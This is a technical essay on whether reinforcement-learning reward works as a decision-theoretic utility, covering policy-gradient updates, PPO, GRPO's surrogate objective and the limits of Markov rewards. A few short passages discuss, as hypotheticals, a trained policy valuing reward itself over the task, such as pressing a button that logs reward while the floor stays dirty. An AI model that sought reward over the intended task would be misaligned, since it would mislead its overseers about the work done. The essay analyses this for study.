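# Reward as utility: modelling reinforcement learning as a decision-maker

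## Rewards, utilities and what counts as the agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system learns by trial and error. The system acts, a scoring rule assigns the result a number called the reward, and a learning algorithm uses the reward to change how the system acts next time. Researchers have used this method to train programs to play backgammon and Go, and they now use it to shape the answers of large language models.

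In decision theory, the study of rational choice, utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for whoever is choosing, and a rational agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. Reward looks similar, and writers on AI have often described a reinforcement learning system as an agent whose utility is its reward. Whether that description is correct depends on what the reward does in training and, less obviously, on which part of the system is called the agent.

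### The vocabulary of training

Take a robot in an untidy room with a single decision to make: it can tidy or it can idle. The situation it faces is the state, and what it does is the action. Tidying earns a reward of 1 and idling a reward of 0. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. In a modern system the policy is usually a neural network, and its parameters, written θ, are the adjustable numbers inside the network. A large network has billions of them, but the robot can make do with one. Let it tidy with probability

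p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

a formula that turns any value of θ into a number between 0 and 1. At θ = 0 the robot tidies half the time. At θ = 2 it tidies about 88% of the time, and at θ = −2 about 12%.

The expected return, J(θ), is the average reward that a policy with parameters θ collects. For the robot,

J(θ) = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

so J rises with θ towards a ceiling of 1, which no finite θ reaches. J is a property of the whole policy and never turns up as a reward. Any single attempt by the robot with θ = 2 earns either 0 or 1; the 0.88 is something that an observer could only estimate by watching many attempts.

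Most tasks take more than one step, and an action may pay off late. The usual treatment is to add up the rewards with a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks each reward according to how long it takes to arrive:

J(θ) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ is the reward at the second, and E is the average over all random outcomes, including the policy's own random choices. Suppose the robot has two steps. It can sweep by hand and earn 1 each time, for a return of 1 + γ, or it can spend the first step fetching a vacuum cleaner, earn nothing for that, and then earn 3, for a return of 3γ. Fetching the vacuum cleaner gives the higher return only if γ is above one half. The best policy therefore depends on the designer's choice of γ as well as on the rewards.

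A task with this structure, in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, is a Markov decision process. The same terms apply fairly easily to language models. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training such models from people's judgements, the policy is "the model being trained", its action is the text it writes in reply to a prompt, and the reward comes from another model that scores the reply.

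### What decision theory means by utility

Utility starts from the other end. The decision theorist begins with an agent that already has preferences, and looks for numbers that represent them. A utility function U assigns a number to each outcome o in such a way that the agent always prefers the action a with the largest value of

Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

that is, the utility of each outcome weighted by the probability that the action leads to it. Say a householder gives 1 to a clean floor, 0 to a dirty floor after an hour of wasted effort, and 0.5 to a dirty floor and an hour's rest. The 0.5 has an exact meaning: the householder would as soon have the rest as toss a coin between the other two outcomes. If sweeping works four times in five, its expected utility is 0.8, and the householder sweeps. Had the numbers been 10, 0 and 5, every choice would have come out the same.

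The householder's utilities summarise a pattern of choice, which has to be orderly enough for such a summary to exist. They need not be found anywhere in the householder's head. Rewards, by contrast, come from a scoring rule that a designer writes before there is any behaviour to summarise, and the learning algorithm uses them as input. Multiplying every reward by ten would leave the ranking of policies unchanged but could make the algorithm take bigger steps. The reward may also turn out to be the utility that best summarises the resulting behaviour, but this is an empirical claim that could be false.

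### Drawing the robot's choice

The claim that an agent's choices affect its utility is causal, and causal influence diagrams are a standard way to draw such claims. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) applies them to reinforcement learning and to several proposals for building AI safely. Each diagram is a set of nodes with arrows between them, where squares stand for decisions, diamonds for utilities and circles for everything else.

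The robot's diagram has four nodes, from left to right: a circle for the room as the robot finds it, a square for the choice between tidying and idling, a circle for the condition of the floor afterwards, and a diamond for the reward. An arrow runs from the square to the second circle because tidying changes the floor, and another runs from the second circle to the diamond because the scoring rule depends on the floor's condition. A solid arrow also connects the first circle to the second. A dotted arrow from the first circle to the square is an information link, which means the robot can take the initial state of the room into account when it chooses. The robot's choice can depend only on things that have such a link to it.

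The solid arrows are claims about interventions. Intervening on a variable means setting its value from outside and letting everything else run as before. As Everitt and colleagues explain, a path of arrows should lead from X to Y if and only if an intervention that changes X could change Y. For example, sending in a cleaner makes the reward 1 even if the robot idles, but typing a 1 into the reward log leaves the floor dirty. These interventions show that the clean floor produces the reward, and not the reverse. The ordinary records alone could not show this, because the clean floor and the 1 always occur together in them.

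Using the square and the diamond means assuming that something makes the decision in order to get a high value in the diamond. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the diagram doesn't prove this. They adopt what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, which holds that we can legitimately treat a system as having a goal as long as doing so predicts its behaviour well.

The drawing above puts the square on the robot's action, but it could equally go on θ, with an arrow from θ to the action. The action would then become a circle, a chance event whose probability θ determines. Nothing physical changes, but the decision-maker in the new drawing is whatever sets θ, and during training that is not the robot.

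### Three things called "the agent"

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) observe that the field has a standard mathematical model of an environment, the Markov decision process, but no standard model of an agent. They think researchers who have to say what the agent is often make the mistake of naming a particular learning algorithm, which is only one example of what an agent might be. Without a standard definition, "the RL agent" has come to mean at least three things.

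"The agent" can mean the whole training process, including the learning algorithm, its data and its repeated updates. It can also mean the trained policy, whose parameters are fixed once training stops, or a system that keeps learning while it acts, as an animal does. Abel and colleagues want researchers to pay more attention to this last kind of system, and complain that they tend to picture learning as a search that ends once it has found a solution.

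The differences show up when the reward changes. Suppose the householder trains the robot until θ = 2 and then reverses the scoring, so that idling earns 1 and tidying 0. The trained policy still tidies 88% of the time, and its average reward drops to 0.12. If the householder restarts the training process under the new scoring, it will push θ down until the robot mostly idles. A robot that keeps learning while it works will start out tidying and gradually stop. Whether "the agent" responds to reward, and how quickly, therefore depends on which of these three the term refers to.

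Everyday usage mixes these senses. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an online course, notes that the policy is in effect the agent's brain, so people often substitute "policy" for "agent", as in "The policy is trying to maximize reward." This is harmless as shorthand among engineers. Taken literally, though, it attributes an aim to the trained policy, and the only evidence for that aim so far is how the training process works.

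The best-known definition in the field also leaves open what does the maximising. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, in their standard textbook, define reinforcement learning as learning what to do "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". The maximiser could be the procedure that adjusts the policy, or the policy that results. Sutton and Barto mostly have in mind a single learner that also makes the decisions, for which the question hardly comes up. They add, in a passage that Abel and colleagues quote, that such an agent need never reach the maximum, and is only "always trying to increase the amount of reward it receives". That description fits the robot that learns while it works, but not a frozen policy, which may receive no reward at all.

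Everitt and colleagues call the agent's utility in the frozen case "a kind of fiction". They still consider it useful, because the policy acts as if it were optimising the reward function it had in training, so one can predict its behaviour from that function. This is roughly right for the robot at θ = 2, apart from the 12% of the time it spends idling. For a large network in a situation unlike any in its training, this claim is a hypothesis that needs testing.

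### Two targets

Alex Turner argued in an essay that trained systems will not in general come to value reward for its own sake. In an online discussion of the essay, the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested distinguishing the algorithm's optimization target from the policy's optimization target, and no longer talking about the target of "the RL agent", which could mean either. He drew a comparison with evolution, in which natural selection favours genetic fitness even though humans do not go through life trying to maximise it. Similarly, we cannot safely infer what a training algorithm selected for from what the resulting policy pursues, or the reverse.

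In the robot's case, the algorithm's target is a high J(θ). The policy's target might be a clean floor, a 1 in the log, or something nobody thought of that happened to go with both. The policy might also have no target. The one-parameter robot in effect flips a weighted coin to choose its actions, and it would be odd to say that it wants anything, though the procedure that set the weight did push towards higher reward. The distinction still holds when a single system keeps learning while it acts, because the part that changes θ and the part that picks the next action can have different targets.

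Some of the trouble may come from the word "reward". *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues for "reinforcement" instead, because "reward" connotes pleasure and so suggests that a policy will seek it out. The essay concedes that "reinforcement" is nonstandard in this use and needs explaining. A neutral word would stop readers from inferring from the name alone that policies seek reward, but that conclusion may still be true of some policies.

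K. Eric Drexler, then writing for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, stated the separation early and bluntly in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that reinforcement learning systems are typically distinct from the agents they produce, and that both are distinct from the developers, who keep or discard learning algorithms for their own reasons. On his account, a reinforcement learning system runs agents in environments, records the results and computes improved controllers. The agents' rewards are not rewards to that system. If anything, running agents to collect them uses up its resources. The product need not be an agent either, since researchers had already used reinforcement learning to design the architecture of image-recognition networks.

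He also denied that reward behaves like utility, even within a single project. When DeepMind trained agents on many Atari games together, the games' scores had no common unit, so the researchers could not simply scale them and add them up. They had to keep adjusting the scores to produce a useful learning signal for each game at each stage of training. When many copies of an agent pool their experience, no copy learns from its own rewards alone.

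Drexler's account is persuasive as a description of engineering practice, and it rules out the picture of a little creature inside the computer that collects points. It is a weaker objection to modelling training as a decision-maker. The training process receives no reward, but in decision theory utility is not something an agent receives. People make wills, for example, and care about outcomes they will never experience. The model requires only that the process select parameters as a maximiser of J(θ) would, and Drexler himself allows that it can sometimes be useful to treat these systems as agents in pursuit of reward. He adds that his distinctions do not guarantee safety, since a learning system with free access to the internet and the objective of moving money into certain accounts could do a great deal of harm.

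The claim that a reinforcement learning agent has reward as its utility raises three separate questions, and answering yes to one does not commit anyone to answering yes to the others. The first is whether a discounted sum of rewards has the structure that decision theory requires of a utility, whatever the agent may be. The second is whether the training process acts as an agent that chooses θ to maximise J(θ). The third is whether the trained policy pursues reward, in the sense that it would choose reward without the task over the task without reward. One could offer a more capable version of the robot a choice between a button that writes a 1 in the log and leaves the floor dirty, and a floor to clean with the log switched off. In training, the clean floor and the 1 always came together, so a perfect training record is compatible with either choice.

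## What a policy-gradient update does with the reward

All of these questions depend on what the reward does during training. For policy-gradient methods, which are used in much of the current reinforcement learning on language models, we can work this out with a few lines of calculus. These methods change θ in the direction that should raise the expected return J(θ).

### From expected return to an update

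Take a task with a single decision. Write π(a) for the probability that the policy gives to action a, and r(a) for the reward that a earns. Then

J(θ) = Σ π(a) × r(a)

with the sum running over all possible actions. The gradient of J, written ∇J, is the list of slopes that gives how fast J rises with each parameter. If the reward for a given action stays the same whatever θ is, only π(a) has a slope, and

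∇J = Σ r(a) × ∇π(a)

Nobody can compute this sum for a language model, because the actions are all the texts the model could write. Averaging over samples doesn't work yet either, since the terms carry no probabilities. A standard identity supplies them. The slope of a logarithm is the slope of the quantity divided by the quantity itself, so ∇log π(a) = ∇π(a) / π(a), or

∇π(a) = π(a) × ∇log π(a)

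Putting this into the sum gives

∇J = Σ π(a) × r(a) × ∇log π(a) = E[r(a) × ∇log π(a)]

which is an average over the policy's own actions. A single action now yields an estimate that is right on average. The algorithm samples an action a, observes its reward r, and sets

θ ← θ + α × r × ∇log π(a)

where α is the step size. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, named this kind of rule REINFORCE and proved that, with a constant step size, the average update is exactly α∇J.

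∇log π(a) is the direction to move the parameters θ to make the action just taken more probable. It can be computed without knowing the reward, which only multiplies it. A reward of 2 moves θ twice as far as a reward of 1, a reward of 0 leaves θ unchanged, and a negative reward moves θ in the opposite direction. The update doesn't use the gradient of the reward or a description of what earned it, and the policy doesn't need the reward as an input. Williams points out that such algorithms work by correlating random variations in behaviour with variations in the reward, without any model of how one leads to the other. An action that the policy never samples produces no update.

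The update changes little for longer tasks. The probability of an episode is the product of the policy's probabilities for the actions and the environment's probabilities for the states. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the environment's terms don't depend on θ, so they drop out of the gradient. This leaves the sum of ∇log π over all the actions taken, multiplied by the return. The step where the robot fetches the vacuum cleaner has no reward of its own, but the update still weights it by the full return of 3γ. Spreading credit over every step is crude, and Williams found the episodic version of his algorithm especially slow.

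A language model's answer is a sequence of small choices, and the update gives them all the same weight. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) grades the reasoning and the final answer separately, but the reward in its set-up depends only on the final answer. When a faulty argument happens to reach the right answer, the update therefore makes that argument more probable too. The paper's thesis is that this reward still encourages correct reasoning.

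### The robot, and ten extra points

For the robot, the slope of log π(tidy) is 1 − p and the slope of log π(idle) is −p. Suppose θ starts at 0, where p = 0.5, and the step size is 1. If the robot tidies, it earns 1 and θ rises by 1 × 0.5, which raises p from 0.50 to about 0.62. If it idles, it earns 0 and θ stays the same. The average step is therefore 0.25, which equals the true slope of J, p(1 − p).

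Adding 10 to both rewards changes nothing in decision theory, since a householder who prefers 1 to 0 also prefers 11 to 10, and by the same margin. The expected gradient doesn't change either. Tidying moves θ by 11 × 0.5 = 5.5, idling moves it by 10 × (−0.5) = −5, and the average is still 0.25. But the robot updates after each choice, so if it idles first, the probability of tidying, p, falls from 0.5 to about 0.007.

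The table shows p after one update from θ = 0. The last column averages over the robot's two equally likely actions, and the last row uses a baseline, a number the algorithm subtracts from the reward.

| Rewards for tidying and idling | Baseline | p after tidying | p after idling | Average p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | none | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 11 and 10 | none | 0.996 | 0.007 | 0.50 |
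| 11 and 10 | 10.5 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

All three rows have the same expected gradient, yet the update in the second row brings almost no improvement on average. The gradient describes the effect of an infinitely small step, and these steps are large enough to reach the flat ends of the curve that maps θ to p.

The damage also lasts, because at p = 0.007 the robot nearly always idles, and each reward of 10 for idling lowers θ a little further. The chance that it tidies even once in its next thousand attempts is only about one in three. Williams describes the same effect for a unit of this kind, where learning with an always-positive reward and no baseline becomes a biased random walk that can end at the worse action. His theorem is about the average direction of a step and doesn't guarantee which action learning ends at.

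A step size of 1 makes the effect larger than it would be in most training runs. With a step size of 0.01, the drift towards tidying would outgrow the noise after several hundred attempts. So a constant that makes no difference to a utility maximiser can affect whether a real training run succeeds, and the designer has to train for longer or remove it.

### Baselines and advantages

Removing the constant is easy because the average of ∇log π(a) over the policy's actions is always zero. By the same identity as before,

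E[∇log π(a)] = Σ π(a) × ∇log π(a) = Σ ∇π(a) = 0

since the probabilities always add up to 1 and a constant has no slope. The algorithm can therefore subtract any number b from the reward without changing the average update, as long as b doesn't depend on the action just sampled. With b = 10.5, tidying has a weight of 0.5 and idling a weight of −0.5. Both outcomes then raise θ by 0.25, and the noise is gone.

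Williams notes that any baseline between the two rewards makes every step go towards the better action. His analysis gave no way to choose among these baselines, though experiments had convinced him that a running average of past rewards could greatly speed up learning. The average reward is not always the least noisy choice. At θ = 2 with the original rewards, the average reward is 0.88, but the baseline that removes all the noise is 0.12.

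Nearly all current methods use some version of the advantage, which is the reward minus its reference level, as the weight. An outcome's weight therefore depends on how well the policy is already doing. Suppose a clean floor always earns a reward of 1 and the reference level is the average reward. Tidying then has an advantage of 0.5 when the robot tidies half the time, and 0.12 when it tidies 88% of the time. By contrast, a householder's utility for a clean floor doesn't shrink as clean floors become common, unless their preferences change.

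### PPO: a limit on each update

REINFORCE uses each sample for one update and then discards it, which is wasteful when samples are hard to collect. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which makes several passes over the same batch and became a standard method.

PPO usually takes its baseline from a second network, the value function V, which learns to predict the return from each state. In one common form, the advantage of the action at time t is

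A = r_t + γr_(t+1) + … + γ^(T−t) V(s_T) − V(s_t)

where s_t is the state at time t and T is the time at which the algorithm stops collecting rewards. V appears twice. The V(s_t) at the end is a baseline and does no harm on average even if it is wrong. The V(s_T) stands in for all the rewards after time T, so part of the weight is now a prediction of reward, and an error in it can tilt the update.

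After the first pass, the policy is no longer the one that produced the samples. PPO corrects for this with the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one, and it maximises the average of

min(ratio × A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where "clip" means that values outside the range count as the nearest end of it. A typical ε is 0.2. At the start of the first pass the ratio is 1, and the gradient is the ordinary advantage-weighted one.

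Suppose the robot tidied once at θ = 0, with an advantage of 0.5. One pass raises p from 0.50 to 0.56, and a second raises it to 0.62. The ratio is now 1.24, above the limit of 1.2, so the objective is flat and further passes don't change p. Without the limit, repeated passes would keep pushing p towards 1 because of this one sample. The limit applies only to increases in p here. If p had fallen instead, the sample would still contribute its full gradient.

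Schulman and colleagues tested the limit on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three runs on each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at ε = 0.2 scored 0.82 on average. Removing the limit scored −0.39, largely because the policy did much worse than random on one task, which was to make a two-legged cheetah run. Policies trained with the clipped objective thus earned far more reward than those trained without the limit, even though clipping ignores some of the available improvement. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes another way to limit the update for language models.

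### GRPO: rewards relative to a group

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, does without the value network. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares them with each other:

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a group has eight answers, each rewarded 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. If two are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58. If six are correct, these become 0.58 and −1.73. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the policy gradient. *Physics-R1* (2026), which trains a model on physics olympiad problems, drops such prompts.

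Multiplying every reward in a group by ten, or adding ten to each, doesn't change these advantages. Utilities can also be rescaled and shifted this way without changing the choices they imply, but a decision-maker who has to trade one prompt against another needs a common scale, and GRPO resets the scale separately for every prompt. *Video-ToC* (2026), a project on reasoning about video, ran into this problem when its designers wanted to give larger rewards for correct answers to questions that demand more reasoning. The paper notes that making a pass/fail reward larger for some questions than for others has no effect, because the division removes the difference.

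The division can also inflate small differences. If every answer in a group is wrong, but half earn 0.01 for neat formatting and the rest earn nothing, their advantages are 1 and −1, the same as if half had solved the problem. *Physics-R1* recommends pass/fail rewards over its own five-part score partly for this kind of reason, since score differences among wrong answers can reward formatting that requires no physics.

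### The quantity that GRPO climbs

For pass/fail rewards one can work out what GRPO raises instead of the expected reward. Let p now be the model's chance of answering a given prompt correctly. This is also its expected reward on that prompt, so E[r × ∇log π] = ∇p. In a very large group the mean is close to p and the standard deviation is close to √(p(1 − p)). The average update is then

E[(r − p) / √(p(1 − p)) × ∇log π] = ∇p / √(p(1 − p))

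because the subtracted p drops out like any other baseline. By the chain rule this is the gradient of some function F(p) whose slope is 1/√(p(1 − p)). That function is

F(p) = 2·arcsin(√p)

plus any constant. GRPO therefore climbs the average of 2·arcsin(√p) over the prompts, where REINFORCE climbs the average of p.

Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2026) reach the same function in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* and call it a surrogate reward. Davis and Recht (2025) derive it independently in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, along with a formula for groups of any size. They also find that rejection sampling, which trains the model only on its correct answers and averages over those answers, performs gradient ascent on a function close to log p.

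The table shows how much each objective gains when the success rate on one prompt improves. The figures for groups of two and eight come from putting those sizes into Davis and Recht's formula, without the small constant that GRPO adds to the divisor. Only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Objective | 0.01 to 0.10 | 0.50 to 0.60 | 0.90 to 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p: REINFORCE, or GRPO in groups of two | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
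| GRPO in groups of eight | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| 2·arcsin(√p): GRPO in very large groups | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| log p: rejection sampling | 2.30 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

Raising a success rate from 0.50 to 0.60 increases expected reward slightly more than raising it from 0.90 to 0.99, but the second improvement raises GRPO's surrogate more than twice as much. Suppose a network is too small to master two prompts at once and can reach success rates of either 0.60 and 0.90, or 0.50 and 0.99. The first pair has the higher total expected reward, 1.50 against 1.49, but the second has the higher surrogate, 4.51 against 4.27. The disagreement disappears with groups of two and is much weaker with groups of eight, so group size affects which network counts as better.

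GRPO's largest updates still don't necessarily come from prompts that the model nearly always gets right, because the slope ∇p is usually small there. For a one-parameter policy like the robot's, the plain update is p(1 − p) on average and GRPO's is √(p(1 − p)). Both are largest at p = 0.5, but GRPO's falls off more slowly. It is twice the plain update at p = 0.5 and ten times the plain update at p = 0.99.

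The derivation by Thrampoulidis and colleagues assumes large groups, fresh samples for every update, no clipping, and no penalty for moving away from the starting model. They add that averaging the advantages, the numbers GRPO uses as weights, doesn't recover the surrogate, because the advantages in a group always sum to zero. Their average is therefore the same for a hopeless model as for an excellent one, so training can't be increasing it.

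### Whether the division matters

Davis and Recht doubt that the choice of objective matters much. All of these functions rise with p, so on a single prompt they have the same maximum. A network flexible enough to answer every prompt correctly would also reach the same optimum under any of them. Davis and Recht compare the dispute over GRPO and REINFORCE to arguing over two standard loss functions in classification, and see no reason to prefer any transformation to plain p. But they concede that the practical effects are hard to guess with many prompts, which is the normal case.

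A small experiment by Thrampoulidis and colleagues suggests that the weighting can change the trained model even when the reward stays the same. They trained a language model with half a billion parameters on arithmetic problems of the form a × b + c × d, using a pass/fail reward, and varied only how the algorithm turned rewards into advantages. Some versions aimed to get at least one correct answer in K attempts. Raising the K used in training generally improved the model's success over many attempts and worsened it over few. They call these results preliminary, and one small model on one kind of problem is limited evidence.

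They also describe a version of the surrogate with an added bonus for uncertainty. If the bonus is large enough, the objective peaks at a success rate below 1. That target can't be inferred from the reward alone, which is still 1 for every correct answer and 0 for every wrong one.

GRPO keeps the division, as do *Physics-R1* and *Video-ToC*, both from spring 2026. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) drops it and subtracts only the average reward of the other answers in the group, which gives an unbiased estimate of ∇p. Thrampoulidis and colleagues say that researchers still debate whether the division is needed. They cite a 2025 comparison by Khatri and colleagues in which RLOO was competitive with GRPO, and other researchers who attribute GRPO's success mainly to subtracting the mean.

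"Maximises expected reward" therefore describes REINFORCE and RLOO exactly, if it means that the average update points along the gradient of J(θ). It is equally accurate for the start of PPO's first pass over a batch, provided the value network predicts later rewards correctly, but it fits later passes only roughly. GRPO with large groups departs from it more systematically. Expected utility is linear in probability, so raising the chance of success by 0.1 adds the same utility from any starting point, whereas 2·arcsin(√p) is not linear in p. One can still model GRPO as a decision-maker with a utility function, but that utility is a function of the success rates on the prompts, which the algorithm estimates from sampled rewards.

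## When a reward function can be read as a utility function

Removing the learning algorithm leaves a rule that gives each step a number, and a discount factor γ used in adding the numbers up. Whether that sum can serve as a utility depends on the preferences it is meant to represent. Some rankings of possible futures fit such a sum and others don't, and decision theorists have worked out fairly exactly which ones do.

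### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern established when a utility function can represent someone's preferences. Their theorem is about lotteries, which are outcomes with a probability attached to each. Write A ≽ B if the householder likes lottery A at least as much as B, and A ~ B if the householder is indifferent. The lottery pA + (1 − p)C gives A with probability p and C otherwise. The theorem has four axioms:

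- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Independence: A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C, for any C and any p strictly between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, then pA + (1 − p)C ~ B for some p.

Preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some function u ranks lotteries the same way and gives each lottery the average utility of its outcomes. This u is unique except that one can multiply it by a positive number and add a constant. One such u assigns 1 to the best outcome, 0 to the worst, and to each outcome in between its break-even probability from the continuity axiom. The householder's 0.5 for an hour's rest came from this procedure. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) contains machine-checked proofs of the theorem.

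In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) defend independence by imagining that someone has already tossed the coin but not yet shown it. If it landed on C, the choice between A and B makes no difference, and otherwise only the preference between A and B matters.

Completeness is easier to doubt. In their essay on the field's dogmas, Abel and colleagues point out that someone may have no ranking of happiness against justice, which is different from ranking them equal. Anyone who writes a reward function still has to put both on one scale.

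The independence axiom makes utility linear in probabilities, but GRPO's surrogate objective is not linear in them. The axiom also implies that choosing randomly between two options is never better than choosing the better one, yet many learning algorithms add a bonus for acting unpredictably. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) reconciles such bonuses with the axioms by applying independence only to chance events in the environment, not to the agent's own random choices.

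### From preferences over histories to rewards

In reinforcement learning, the natural outcome is a whole history, the sequence of everything the agent observes and does. If the householder's preferences over lotteries of histories satisfy the four axioms, each history has a utility. One can then define the reward for a step as the amount by which that step changes the utility of the history so far. These rewards add up to the utility of the complete history, so in this sense a reward always exists. However, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that such a reward can depend on everything that has happened and may need a complete memory to compute.

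Practitioners want a Markov reward, one that depends only on the latest step. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, observes that whether the hypothesis is true depends on what one means by goals and purposes. Bowling and colleagues take them to be preferences over histories, and look for the extra condition that makes a Markov reward possible.

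Write t·A for the history that begins with step t and continues as A. Their condition, temporal γ-indifference, is that for every step t and all A and B,

1/(1 + γ) (t·A) + γ/(1 + γ) B ~ 1/(1 + γ) (t·B) + γ/(1 + γ) A

where γ lies between 0 and 1 and may depend on t. The formula looks odd because it expresses a claim about sizes using nothing but indifference between lotteries. Replacing each lottery by its expected utility and rearranging gives

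u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ × (u(A) − u(B))

Adding the same step before two futures multiplies the difference in their utilities by γ. When γ = 1, the householder doesn't mind which of two equally likely futures the extra step delays, even if one is much better.

The reward now follows in two lines. Let B be the empty history, with utility 0, so that t·B is the single step t. Define r(t) as the utility of that step alone. Then

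u(t·A) = r(t) + γ × u(A)

and applying the same equation to A, then to what follows, gives r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … if γ is constant. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences have this form if and only if they satisfy the four axioms and temporal γ-indifference. Critics of the hypothesis can accept this. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025), which presents open-ended evolution as a different kind of goal-directed behaviour, doesn't contest the theorem.

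The reward r is unique except for a positive scale factor, so unlike an ordinary utility, it doesn't allow an added constant. Suppose one robot tidies in one step and stops, for a reward of 1, while another wastes two steps first and earns 0, 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, their returns are 1 and 0.81. Adding 10 to every reward changes the returns to 11 and about 27.9, so wasting time is now better. Adding a constant didn't change the ranking when the robot had a single decision, because every attempt then had the same length.

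### The discount factor

A constant γ is a further assumption, and the axioms don't supply it. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh start from a weaker condition, memorylessness, under which t·A ≽ t·B exactly when A ≽ B. The past then has no effect on how the householder compares futures. Together with the four axioms this gives

u(t·A) = r(t) + m(t) × u(A)

where the multiplier m(t) can be any positive number and can differ from step to step. To get a plain sum, with m(t) = 1 throughout, they need a stronger condition called additivity, which allows a planner to optimise each part of a history separately.

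*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) derives a similar formula from seven axioms and shows what a constant γ rules out. In its example, an agent walks forever along a cliff on a low, middle or high path, with utilities of 100, 0 and 50, and it can jump down but not climb. Pitis also assigns utilities to four routes that begin on a higher path. Nothing about these utilities looks irrational, but no three-state model with a constant γ fits them. At γ = 0.9, the rewards that fit the other routes imply utilities of −30 for staying on the low path and −20 for staying on the middle one, instead of 100 and 0, so they also rank the two paths in the wrong order.

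He also proves that for any preferences satisfying his axioms, and any constant γ below 1, some reward function gives the best policy exactly its true utility. But that reward function can reverse the order of other policies. This would matter little to a planner who could go straight to the best policy, but it matters in training, which moves from one imperfect policy to another and usually ends with an imperfect one.

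### Goals that no Markov reward expresses

A designer who wants a particular deterministic policy that depends only on the current state can always write a reward function for it, by giving 1 for the action the policy would take and −1 for any other. But the designer has to know the policy already. When the goal is instead a set of acceptable policies or a ranking of all policies, sometimes no reward function can express it.

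*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two states and two actions, where the task is to take a different action in each state. Suppose the robot mops the kitchen and then the bathroom, and can use a red or a blue mop in each. For hygiene, the householder wants a different mop used in each room, but doesn't care which goes where. The rewards are k_red and k_blue in the kitchen, and b_red and b_blue in the bathroom.

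| Mops used | Return | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| red, then blue | k_red + γb_blue | yes |
| blue, then red | k_blue + γb_red | yes |
| red, then red | k_red + γb_red | no |
| blue, then blue | k_blue + γb_blue | no |

The two acceptable returns add up to k_red + k_blue + γ(b_red + b_blue), and so do the two unacceptable ones. Because the totals are equal, no choice of rewards or discount can make each acceptable return higher than each unacceptable one.

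Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to temporal γ-indifference, under which adding the same first step to two futures can shrink the difference between them but can't reverse it. The householder's preferences violate this condition because the preferred bathroom mop depends on which mop was used in the kitchen. The designer can easily fix this by including a record of the kitchen mop in the bathroom state and giving a reward of 1 for picking the other one. Whether a reward function can express the goal therefore depends on how the designer describes the state as well as on the goal.

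Such tasks are not rare, at least in small environments. Abel, Dabney and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting they tried, and checked whether some reward made exactly those policies optimal. Most of the environments had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no such reward, and these sets became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. A reward function that expresses the designer's goal in one environment may therefore fail to express it in another.

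Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, require a reward to rank every policy correctly, because training in a complex environment seldom finds the best one. They prove that a single reward can do this for a goal that combines several rewards only if the goal is equivalent to a weighted sum of them. Suppose the householder scores cleanliness and quiet, and judges a policy by the lower of its two average scores. Vacuuming scores 1 and 0, idling scores 0 and 1, and choosing between them by coin toss scores 0.5 on both. The coin toss is best by the householder's standard, but any weighted sum gives it the average of the other two totals, so it can't score higher than both. Goals that use strict priorities or minimum thresholds also can't be captured by a single reward, except in degenerate cases.

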